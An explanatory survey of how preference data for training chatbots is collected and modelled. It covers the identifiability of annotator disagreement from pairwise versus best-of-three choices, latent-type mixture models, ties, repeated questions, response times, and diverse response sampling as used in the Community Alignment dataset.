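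Assuming that nobody dislikes a trait is riskier for chatbot responses, where the assumption has to hold for every annotator. If a developer wrongly assumed that nobody dislikes playfulness, the 70–30 population would appear to contain 40% who like it and 60% who barely care. The fit to the pairwise data would be almost perfect, even though the results would omit the 30% who dislike playfulness.

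### A few types of annotator

A developer could also assume that annotators belong to a few latent types, groups with shared tastes that aren't labeled in the data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that pairwise comparisons can then be enough to recover the types, even with one answer per person. Their model lets each type give each response any score, without requiring a list of features. If there are two types, each following the Bradley-Terry model, and at least five responses, the shares of people preferring each response in each pair almost always fit only one combination of scores and group sizes.

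Counting unknowns roughly shows why five responses are needed. With four responses, each of the two types has three unknown score gaps, and the proportion of people in the first type is also unknown, which makes seven unknowns. But four responses form only six pairs, and each pair gives one share to fit. With five responses there are nine unknowns and ten pairs. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee a single solution, so the proof uses algebraic geometry to show that there is almost always exactly one.

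"Almost always" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so if we drew the scores and group sizes at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. The example of opposite tastes is one of these exceptions, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. When one type's scores are the negatives of the other's, their answers partly or wholly cancel on every pair, however many responses we collect.

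A divisive topic could split annotators into two groups with nearly opposite tastes, though exact opposites may be unlikely. Suppose half of the annotators have a taste of +2 for playfulness and half have −1.8. A developer would need more than 50,000 pairwise comparisons among A, B and C to have an 80% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that everyone shares one taste. About 35 best-of-three choices would give the same chance, because annotators would choose the neutral response 13% of the time instead of 33%. Both sample sizes assume that people follow Luce's rule exactly.

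Rankings and larger choice sets can identify two types without exceptions. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, assume that each type ranks responses according to its own Plackett-Luce model. They prove that any of the following is enough to identify two types:

- each annotator's top three responses, in order
- some annotators' top two in order, plus pairwise comparisons from others
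- rankings of four responses
- best-of choices from sets of two, three and four responses

Choices from sets of two and three are not enough by this stricter standard, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show that choices from sets of three almost always identify two types if there are at least four responses in total. Unlike the theorem about three options, these results do not use features. When a developer knows the features, choices about one set of responses also give information about tastes that apply to every other set. Without features, each response adds an unknown score for every type.

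Even full rankings can fail to identify types if there are too many of them. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that $k$ types are not identifiable from rankings of $2k - 1$ or fewer responses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Rankings of four cannot identify three types, and rankings of nine cannot identify five, though developers do not usually fit types to each prompt separately. A program told to find three types would still return three, but a quite different three might fit equally well. The paper warns researchers to be careful when interpreting the types they find.

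### What if people do not follow Luce's rule?

The three-option theorem allows any variation in tastes between people, but it assumes that each person's choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The consumer choice experiments give reasons to doubt that assumption. In the three-tone example, the evidence for strong opposing tastes is that the neutral response gets only 12% of choices. The compromise effect, which favours middle options, would raise that share.

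Suppose it rose to 20%. If we assume two opposing groups of equal size, the strength of taste that fits this share solves

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{t} + e^{-t}} = 0.20$$

The solution is about 1.32, so the developer would conclude that tastes were ±1.32 when they were ±2. A rise of 17.5 points, the average in Simonson's experiments, would raise the neutral response's share to 29% and reduce the inferred tastes to ±0.64. If that share rose above a third, no distribution of tastes could fit the data, and the developer would at least know that something was wrong.

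The developer could also make the opposite error and infer disagreement where there is none. Annotators who don't care about tone might overlook the neutral response because the other two stand out more. If they chose it only 20% of the time and split the rest evenly, the developer would infer opposing tastes of ±1.32. Pairwise data would not reveal either error, because every pair splits 50–50 whether the tastes are ±2, ±1.32 or 0. Changing the distance between the tones is a partial check, but a model with a flexible distribution of tastes can fit the data despite many errors of this kind.

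Conclusions from pairwise comparisons also depend on the choice model. In the 70–30 population, A beat C less often than a single logistic curve would predict, which suggested that people's tastes differed. But the same data could come from people who all have a taste of +2 and accidentally give the opposite answer 30% of the time. With one comparison per person, flipping 30% of the answers has the same effect on the data as reversing the tastes of 30% of the people.

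In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a version of this result without assuming a logistic curve. They consider a single question that forces people to choose between two responses, and suppose that anyone without a preference picks at random. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone wavers between the responses, that half of the people consistently prefer each one, or that nobody has a preference. If 70% choose A and 30% choose B, up to 60% of the answers could come from people with no preference. Their random picks would add 30% to each side, and the remaining 40% would come from people who prefer A.

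Saravanan and colleagues define lasting disagreement as the variance, across people, of how strongly each person leans towards one response. This lean runs from −1, for someone who always chooses B, to +1, for someone who always chooses A. For the 70–30 split, the variance could be anything from 0, if everyone chooses A 70% of the time, to 0.84, if 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. No amount of anonymous data on that question would narrow the range. Asking the same person twice or allowing people to abstain supplies some of the missing information, but Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data.

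### Finding types with EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, a method that finds latent types and trains a separate chatbot for each. It combines direct preference optimization with expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. The developer chooses a number of types $K$ and makes $K$ copies of the chatbot. The method then repeats two steps.

In the first step, it estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type. If $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of type $k$'s share of the population, and $P_k(a)$ is the probability that copy $k$ assigns to an annotator's answer $a$, then the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ is

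$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_{a} P_k(a)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_{a} P_l(a)}$$

The products run over all of annotator $i$'s answers. For example, suppose two copies already match tastes of +2 and −2, and the types are equally common. An annotator who chooses the playful response from the three tones has a 98% probability of belonging to the first type. If she chooses the neutral one, the probability stays at 50%, because both types choose it equally often.

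The second step updates the sizes of the types and trains each copy on everyone's answers, weighted by these probabilities. An annotator with a 98% probability of belonging to the first type has much more influence on the first copy than on the second. The experiments used five rounds. The results depend on the starting point, so Chidambaram and colleagues began with groups from a simpler clustering method. A later step can combine the copies into a single chatbot.

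They tested whether three options help by simulating three groups of people with different personalities. The simulated people chose among short phrases from a dataset of 990, each of which scores −1, 0 or +1 on one of five personality traits. The first group (30% of the population) likes phrases that express openness and extraversion and dislikes those that express neuroticism. The second (30%) has exactly the opposite tastes, and the third (40%) likes phrases that express conscientiousness and agreeableness.

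Each simulated person answered one question about either two or three phrases. The researchers trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small language model, and tested how often the best copy for each personality favoured the phrase that personality preferred.

| Training method | First personality | Second (opposite of first) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
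| Simple clustering, three options | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| Simple clustering, two options | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Separate models with known personalities | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

The results broadly fit the theory. With two options, EM-DPO did little better than guessing for the two opposite personalities, and three options raised its accuracy for both. Accuracy for the third personality, which had no opposite to cancel it, was slightly lower with three options than with two, and highest without clustering. EM-DPO's accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 60% with three options and 58% with two. The single model also reached 58%.

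These gains are too small to be conclusive. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy was measured on that many, chance could easily move it by 6 percentage points, and the largest gain from adding a third option was 7. A choice among three phrases also carries more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra information rather than from solving the identification problem.

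The advantage of three options is clearer in the reward margin, which measures how much more strongly a copy favours the preferred phrase over the rejected one than the original model does. With EM-DPO, adding the third option raised the margin from 0.116 to 0.152 for the first personality, from 0.134 to 0.423 for the second and from 0.585 to 0.729 for the third. But simple clustering with three options reached 0.246 for the first personality, higher than EM-DPO.

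EM-DPO was still far less accurate than models trained with known personalities. Those models had a large amount of correctly labelled data, so the gap doesn't show how much better a clustering method could do with one answer per person. Although there were only three personalities, the researchers chose four copies after checking performance on extra data from each simulated group. A real developer would not have data sorted by hidden group.

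A separate test used pairwise comparisons but gave EM-DPO 32 answers from each simulated person. The answers followed national survey results from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Compared with a single model for everyone, EM-DPO's clustering raised accuracy for Britain from 0.681 to 0.710 and for Pakistan from 0.754 to 0.767, but lowered it for Indonesia from 0.732 to 0.715 and for Mexico from 0.754 to 0.747. Britain, which gained the most, was the smallest group.

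No human annotators took part in either test. The simulated people in the personality experiment followed Luce's rule exactly, so the results can't show whether a third option would still help if people's choices depended on the other responses they saw.

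## What do richer formats add, and what do they cost?

Asking for the best of three responses can reveal disagreement that pairwise comparisons miss, but it gives annotators more to read. Developers can also get more information from rankings, repeated questions, a "no preference" option or a record of how long people take to answer. Each of these has a drawback and works only under certain assumptions.

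### Information per question

The answer to a question with $m$ possible replies conveys at most $\log_2 m$ bits. That is 1 bit for a pairwise comparison, 2 bits for a best-of-four choice, about 4.6 bits for a full ranking of four responses and about 11.2 bits for rating four responses from 1 to 7. But some of those bits may be random error. An annotator who answers a pairwise comparison by flipping a coin supplies one full bit but tells the developer nothing about the responses.

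A more useful comparison is how precisely the replies measure the gaps between scores. Suppose four responses are about equally good and annotators follow Luce's rule, or the Plackett-Luce model when they rank. With $n$ pairwise comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs, the variance of the estimated gap between A and B is $12/n$. With $n$ best-of-four choices it is $8/n$, so one such choice gives as much information about the gap as 1.5 comparisons. The table gives the same calculation for full rankings and for best-worst scaling, a survey method in which people name the best and the worst option in a set.

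| Format | Possible replies | Most bits | Worth in pairwise comparisons | Responses to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4 |

If reading is most of the work, choosing the best of four gives less information for the same effort than two separate comparisons, while a full ranking gives almost twice as much as the two comparisons. Naming the best and worst gives more than 90% of the information in a full ranking, and the annotator doesn't have to order the middle two.

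Best-of-four choices look better when only the top responses matter. If responses A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, one choice provides as much information about the gap between A and B as 2.3 comparisons. For the gap between C and D, it provides slightly less than one comparison would, because people seldom choose either. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it leaves out what a third option can reveal about how tastes vary.

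### Time and consistency

For long responses, reading and judging seem to take most of an annotator's time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, which turned each annotated pair into about 10 training pairs. Most of these pairs were synthetic, so they were not 10 separate human judgments.

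Comparisons are not clearly faster than ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions both ways, and the difference in time was not significant, though a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers point out that comparing two captions takes about twice as much reading, so the decision itself was probably quicker. Participants also found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous.

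There is better evidence that people agree more when they compare items than when they rate them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five annotators judged the beauty of images in both formats, and the researchers converted the ratings into preferences over the same 612 pairs. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 65.6% of pairs when they compared the images, but on 52.7% when they rated them. However, rating takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, since 50 images need only 50 ratings but form 1,225 pairs.

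None of these studies increased the number of options on screen, so they don't show how quickly time, errors and fatigue grow as annotators go from two responses to four. If a comparison takes 419 seconds, a full ranking of four gives more information per minute if it takes less than about 27 minutes, and a best-of-four choice does if it takes less than about 10. Errors would lower these limits. If ranking made people careless enough to shrink the gaps between scores by a fifth, a ranking would give as much information as about 2.5 comparisons instead of 3.8.

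### Whole rankings and split rankings

Developers could use a K-wise likelihood, such as the Plackett-Luce model, which treats an annotator's ranking of K responses as a single event instead of splitting it into pairs.

In theory, keeping a ranking whole instead of splitting it into pairs makes the scores only slightly more precise. If people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the responses are close in quality, a ranking of four gives as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons when kept whole and 3.6 when split. For a ranking of nine, the figures are 12.3 and 10.8, so its 36 pairs hold only as much information as about 11 independent comparisons.

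Tang and Feng found a much larger difference when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. A reward model ranked several responses to each prompt, and Tang and Feng trained on different parts of the ranking. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the win rates, both raw and corrected for answer length.

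| Training data | Choice model | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Bradley-Terry | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Top two, split into pairs | Bradley-Terry | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Top two, kept whole | Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Best of five | Luce | 48.1% | 41.3% |
| One pair | Mallows-RMJ | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Best of five | Mallows-RMJ | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Top two, kept whole | Mallows-RMJ | 53.0% | 42.0% |

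Keeping the top two whole instead of splitting them raised the win rate by 9 points. This is far more than a small loss of precision would explain, so splitting probably affected training in another way. But richer data did not always help. Under Luce's rule, the top two did no better than a single favourite. The model trained on one pair with Mallows-RMJ did about as well as both. Correcting for length removed most of the advantage over ordinary training on one pair, which suggests the higher win rates came partly from longer answers.

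In Mallows-RMJ, people's choices depend only on the order of the responses, not on the gaps between them. Each response is chosen a fixed fraction as often as the one ranked just above it. If that fraction is one half, people choose among four responses with probabilities of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. The model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this example, the odds of the best response against the third-best are 2 to 1 when the two appear alone, but 4 to 1 when the second-best is also there.

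Longer rankings brought no further gain. With Mallows-RMJ and sets of five, the win rate was 53.0% when the top two were ranked, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the top four, differences small enough to be chance. Tang and Feng suggest that lower positions are harder to judge and that ranking them would burden annotators. But their labels came from a reward model, so the experiment does not measure human fatigue or error.

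A developer can also save effort by choosing which prompts people rank. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues describe a method that picks the prompts whose rankings should most reduce uncertainty about the scores. They prove an upper limit on the method's prediction error that falls as the number of rankings grows. This limit also depends on the number of responses per prompt, but they say a more careful analysis could weaken that dependence, so the limit doesn't establish how long the rankings should be.

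### Asking again and letting people abstain

A developer can learn more about disagreement without putting more responses on screen. Saravanan and colleagues write $\mu$ for people's average lean towards response A, $\tau$ for lasting disagreement (the variance of those leans), and $\alpha$ for the share of answers in which the person has no strict preference. She may be indifferent, unable to compare the responses, or prefer to refuse.

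Anonymous forced choices reveal only $\mu$, since the share choosing A is $(1+\mu)/2$. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha \leq 1-|\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \leq 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

Asking the same people the same question again reveals $\tau$:

$$\tau = P(\text{same answer}) - P(\text{different answer}) - \mu^2$$

In the earlier population divided between tastes of +2 and −2 for playfulness, each person chooses the response she prefers, playful or neutral, 88% of the time. She therefore gives the same answer twice with probability $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%. In the indifferent population, that probability is 50%. Since $\mu$ is 0 in both, $\tau$ is 0.58 in the divided population and 0 in the indifferent one.

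Asking the same question twice can therefore also reveal opposite tastes that cancel, without a third response. To have an 80% chance of telling these two populations apart, a developer would need about 20 people answering twice or about 30 people choosing the best of three. Repeating the question also distinguishes the population with 70% at +2 and 30% at −2 from the one with 40% at +2 and 60% at 0. About 79% of people in the first population would give the same answer both times, compared with 62% in the second.

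Repeating a question doesn't reveal $\alpha$, because someone who doesn't care and someone who is torn between the responses can both answer at random. An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly, as the share of people who use it, but doesn't reveal $\tau$. The developer therefore needs both repeats and an option to abstain to learn all three numbers. The distinction matters because the developer should average out random error, offer different chatbots to people with lasting differences, and ask a better question when people have no preference.

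The proof guarantees success only with a great deal of data. With the settings of Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, it would take about 9,000 people answering twice and 36,000 ordinary comparisons to be 95% sure of the right reaction to a single question. The simulation produced reliable results with 512 ordinary comparisons and at most 64 repeats and 64 answers with an abstention option, but the simulated people behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

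The most doubtful assumption is that a person's two answers are independent once her tastes are fixed. Indifferent people who remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent will look as if they have firm opinions. If 58% of the indifferent population did this, it would reach 79% agreement. Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests that people often lose track of what they chose, which would make the assumption more plausible, but nobody has tested whether this makes repeated answers independent.

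Waiting a few days before repeating a question should weaken people's memory of their first answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. We can't put these figures directly into the formula for $\tau$ because people could also answer "about the same". The drawback of a longer delay is that people's tastes may actually change.

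People may use an abstention option to avoid a tiring decision, or for different reasons that the developer cannot separate. Lasting disagreement between two annotators is also ambiguous, since it can arise because they read the instructions differently.

### Training on ties

Developers often discard ties because the Bradley-Terry model allows only wins and losses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tried two older models that include them. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two responses, then

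$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + \nu w_B}$$

and the probability that B wins has the same form. The rest of the probability goes to ties, and a larger $\nu$ makes them more common. The Davidson model instead keeps the odds of a win for A against a win for B at $w_A$ to $w_B$, as Luce's rule requires:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}{w_A + w_B + 2\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}$$

Chen and colleagues set $\nu$ to 3 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The short letter A has a weight of 4 and the useless response D has a weight of 1. With these settings, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A wins 57% of the time, D wins 8% and they tie 35%. The Davidson model predicts 44%, 11% and 44%.

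A tie option can also reveal opposite tastes, because a strong preference in either direction makes ties less likely. Under the Davidson model, 39% of people in the divided population would call the playful and neutral responses a tie, compared with 50% in the indifferent one. This difference is a weaker signal than a repeated answer. A developer would need about 170 people to detect the difference, and would already have to know $\nu$.

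Chen and colleagues tested the models on translation and summarisation. For translation, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic measure scored them. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the trained model worse, since DPO had to treat one of two nearly equal translations as the winner. With the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, the ties did not make the trained model worse, and they kept it closer to the original.

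In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the Rao-Kupper model to UltraFeedback. In one pair from that dataset, both responses correctly say that Ninette de Valois worked in ballet, and GPT-4 scored both at 8.5, yet a widely used version of the data labels one as preferred. Guo and colleagues treated equal scores as ties and trained on datasets containing up to 30% ties. They report that their method predicted preferences better than DPO. It also did better on data without ties, so some of the improvement must have come from the model's threshold rather than from the information in the ties.

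In both studies, ties came from automatic scores rather than annotators. Human ties may be harder to use. These models treat a tie as evidence that two responses have similar scores, but an annotator may abstain because she can't compare a funny answer with a careful one.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can help measure how strong a preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses these times to estimate the average strength of preference from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues had proved that the choices alone cannot reliably show which response has the higher average reward.

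The method relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about two responses, and the evidence drifts towards the one she prefers at a speed $v$, which is the difference in their value to her. She decides when the total reaches a boundary, $b$ for one response or $-b$ for the other. Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of $2bv$. With them, the average decision time is

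$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

which is shorter when $v$ is larger.

In an earlier example, 25% of people preferred A by 4 points and 75% preferred B by 0.67 points, so their choices split evenly even though A had the higher average reward. If $b = 1$, people who prefer A take 0.48 units of time on average to choose, and people who prefer B take 0.96. People who choose A therefore take 0.73 units on average, and people who choose B 0.96. If A and B swapped places, the choices would still split evenly but people who choose B would be faster, so response times can be used to tell the two cases apart.

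Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time so that averaging the weighted choices gives the average preference, however much people's tastes differ. They estimate the boundary mainly from the fastest answers. With unlimited data, their method identifies the response with the highest average reward, even if each person answers only once.

They tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. For comparison, they estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged the results. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the direction of the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees away from that average, while the Bradley-Terry estimate was 6 or 7 degrees away. The improvement is small, and the task was much simpler than judging chatbot responses.

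The method assumes that all annotators have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If they aren't, a careful annotator with a strong preference could look like a hasty one with a weak preference. The basic model also counts the whole response time as decision time, including time spent reading. In the study of text spans, annotators took about seven minutes per pair, and much of that was probably reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but the real data they used did not come from AI annotation.

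### A few questions per person

Asking each person two different questions can also reveal how tastes vary. Suppose half of a population likes short, playful answers and the other half likes long, formal ones. A question about tone would split 50–50, and so would a question about length, but the same splits would appear if tastes for tone and length were unrelated. If each person answers both questions, everyone who chooses the playful response also chooses the short one, whereas only half would if the tastes were unrelated.

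In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. They assume, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features. Under that assumption, one comparison per person is enough to recover the population's average taste but not how much tastes vary, while two per person are enough to recover the whole distribution.

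The proof for the average taste uses questions that compare responses in every possible direction, such as more playful, shorter, or both at once. Each person favours half of these directions, and the average of the directions she favours points towards her own tastes. If $P(q)$ is the share of people who prefer the response that lies further in direction $q$, the population's average taste is

$$\bar t = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[P(q)\,q\big]$$

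where $c$ depends only on the number of features. With two answers from each person, the developer can also see which preferences go together, and this supplies the information about variation that single answers lack.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The developer must know the relevant features and be able to write two responses that differ in any chosen direction. Everyone's tastes must also have the same overall strength, so nobody is indifferent to everything or cares more than others do. These assumptions allow one comparison per person to reveal the average, which Shirali and colleagues proved is impossible in general. The main proofs also assume that people answer without error, though Ge and colleagues extend the results for several questions to people whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

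A single graded question can replace the two comparisons if it asks whether someone prefers a response by more than a fixed amount. If we asked the population with tastes of +2 and −2 whether the playful response was better than the neutral one by at least one point, half would say yes, while nobody in the indifferent population would. However, this works only if everyone means the same thing by "much better".

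Knowing how tastes vary can change which response a developer should choose. Suppose the developer scores each response by its average reward minus half the standard deviation, to avoid responses that please some people at others' expense. A playful response has an average reward of 0.8 both in the 70–30 population and in the one with 40% at +2 and 60% at 0. Its score is 0.31 in the second population but −0.12 in the 70–30 population, which is worse than the neutral response's 0.

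Collecting more answers from each person means the same budget covers fewer people or prompts. This is easier to justify when the aim is to serve that particular person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates a pool of 20 or 40 responses and asks the user to compare pairs until it finds one she should like. After each comparison, the method rules out all the tastes that conflict with her answer. At one bit per answer, picking one of 20 equally likely responses takes at least five comparisons.

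The method is fast because it assumes that the user never makes a mistake. If she gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, there would be a 41% chance of at least one error in five comparisons, and a single error can rule out her real tastes. When her answers contradict each other, the method uses its best estimate, but it would not detect an error that fits her other answers.

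## How does the choice of answers shown limit what can be learned?

Annotators can only express preferences among the responses they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a developer shows annotators only secular replies, whether four or eight, the annotators' choices contain no information about who would have liked a religious one.

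A developer learns little more from responses that differ slightly than from identical ones. In the earlier example of three tones, about 30 best-of-three choices were enough to distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one. If the tones are only a tenth as far apart, the neutral response gets 32.9% of choices in the divided population and 33.3% in the indifferent one, and the developer would need about 90,000 choices to tell them apart. If all three responses have the same tone, the developer can't distinguish the populations with any number of choices.

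### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared the answers people want with the answers language models give. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The prompts were everyday questions and tasks, such as "Who were the Normans?" or writing a headline for a blog post about a holiday in Miami.

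For 70% of the prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance and personal autonomy. Each choice set contained one response from each end of the dimension, a balanced response, and the default answer of Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B. The model also wrote the other three responses, which the researchers selected by hand.

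The researchers scored each chosen response 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. They averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, these averages centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every direction. The countries were similar to one another, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

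Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced response that people had seen each answer fell on. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on the survey's own responses, it agreed with the labels on those responses 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly every model's average was on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

The researchers report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model average on each of the two dimensions, so it does not mean that chatbots give unwelcome answers 59% of the time.

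The spread in people's scores also includes some noise, because the researchers left out every choice of the default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. An American who saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions would have had only five or six choices left, or about three per dimension. With three choices on a dimension, someone who picked at random among the other three responses would have a 74% chance of averaging above or below 0.5. The models' averages used far more answers, so the models would look more alike than the people even if tastes varied equally in both groups. But this noise would not explain why nearly all the models are on the same side.

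The models' answers were less uniform in other languages. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

### Asking for four different answers

Developers usually have the model write each response in a choice set without reference to the others. For the survey prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked how often a set of four such responses included at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random, did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

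Adding more responses to each set would raise coverage only slowly. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, a coverage of 15% in sets of four would imply a chance of about 4% per response. A pair would then include a traditional response 8% of the time, and a set of eight would include one 28% of the time. Reaching 60% coverage would take 23 responses, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare.

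Zhang and colleagues gave the model a single instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four together, each response makes another of the same kind less likely, which the researchers call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the average coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction did not name either.

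For example, when GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, every response began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four diverse responses together, one suggested that procrastination can be a sign of needing a break, one offered to talk through the task, one proposed starting work for five minutes, and one said that life isn't all about productivity. The method does not always produce this much variety. Qwen2.5-72B, another language model, wrote four responses that all happily agreed to chat.

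### Can a model learn from the more varied answers?

Greater variety helps only if training can use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM, the dataset in which people from many backgrounds discuss values with chatbots. They built three versions of the dataset: one with independent responses from Llama-3.3-70B, one with PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and one with diverse responses that Llama-3.3-70B generated together.

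In this experiment, GPT-4o rather than people chose the preferred responses. It compared the responses to each prompt in pairs and picked the one that best expressed a chosen value, such as traditional values. If several tied, the researchers picked one arbitrarily. They then trained two Llama models to follow these choices, and GPT-4o judged whether each trained model expressed the value more than the original model did. The table gives the win rates for the smaller Llama model after training with direct preference optimization. A rate of 50% means training had no net effect.

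| Value to be learned | Independent responses, one model | Independent responses, 21 models | Diverse responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Training on diverse responses from one model worked much better than training on independent responses from 21 models. When four independent responses are similar, the "most traditional" one may be hardly more traditional than the rest, so a model can learn little from the label. Diverse responses helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary responses already tend to express, because a model needs contrasting examples to learn how to change its responses.

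The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning (training on the preferred responses alone), a form of reinforcement learning, and showing the model ten examples of preferred responses. With diverse responses, they report win rates of around 70–90% for the trained models, but only 55–70% for secular-rational values. They also write that diverse responses improved every result, but in their own figures, when the smaller model saw ten examples of survival-oriented choices, its win rate was 42.8% with diverse responses and 49.4% with responses from 21 models.

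GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values, which may differ from what traditional people want. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.8% for traditional against secular-rational values and 78.3% for survival against self-expression. Its errors matter less for comparing the three datasets, because it labelled and scored them all in the same way.

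A judge might also prefer a trained model's answer because its opening signals the model's values, even if the rest of the answer is ordinary. For example, when asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, one model adapted to secular-rational values began its answer "From a critical and nuanced perspective".

Every version of the dataset was designed around sets of up to four responses. The experiment varied the content of the responses but not their number, so it cannot show whether people reveal more by choosing among four responses than by comparing two. A pair with one religious and one secular reply might be more informative than four secular ones. To separate the effects of content and number, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see either all four of the same diverse responses or only two of them.

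### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the five countries in the survey. In each comparison, an annotator chose the best of four answers. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice.

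Annotators had conversations of two to four turns. In the opening turn, they saw three diverse responses and Llama's default answer. In later turns, they wrote the prompts themselves and saw four diverse responses. The researchers told the model to avoid phrases such as "From Y perspective", which should make it harder for annotators to choose a response based on a perspective label.

The dataset has a median of 67 choices per person, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can study disagreement about a single prompt without pooling similar ones.

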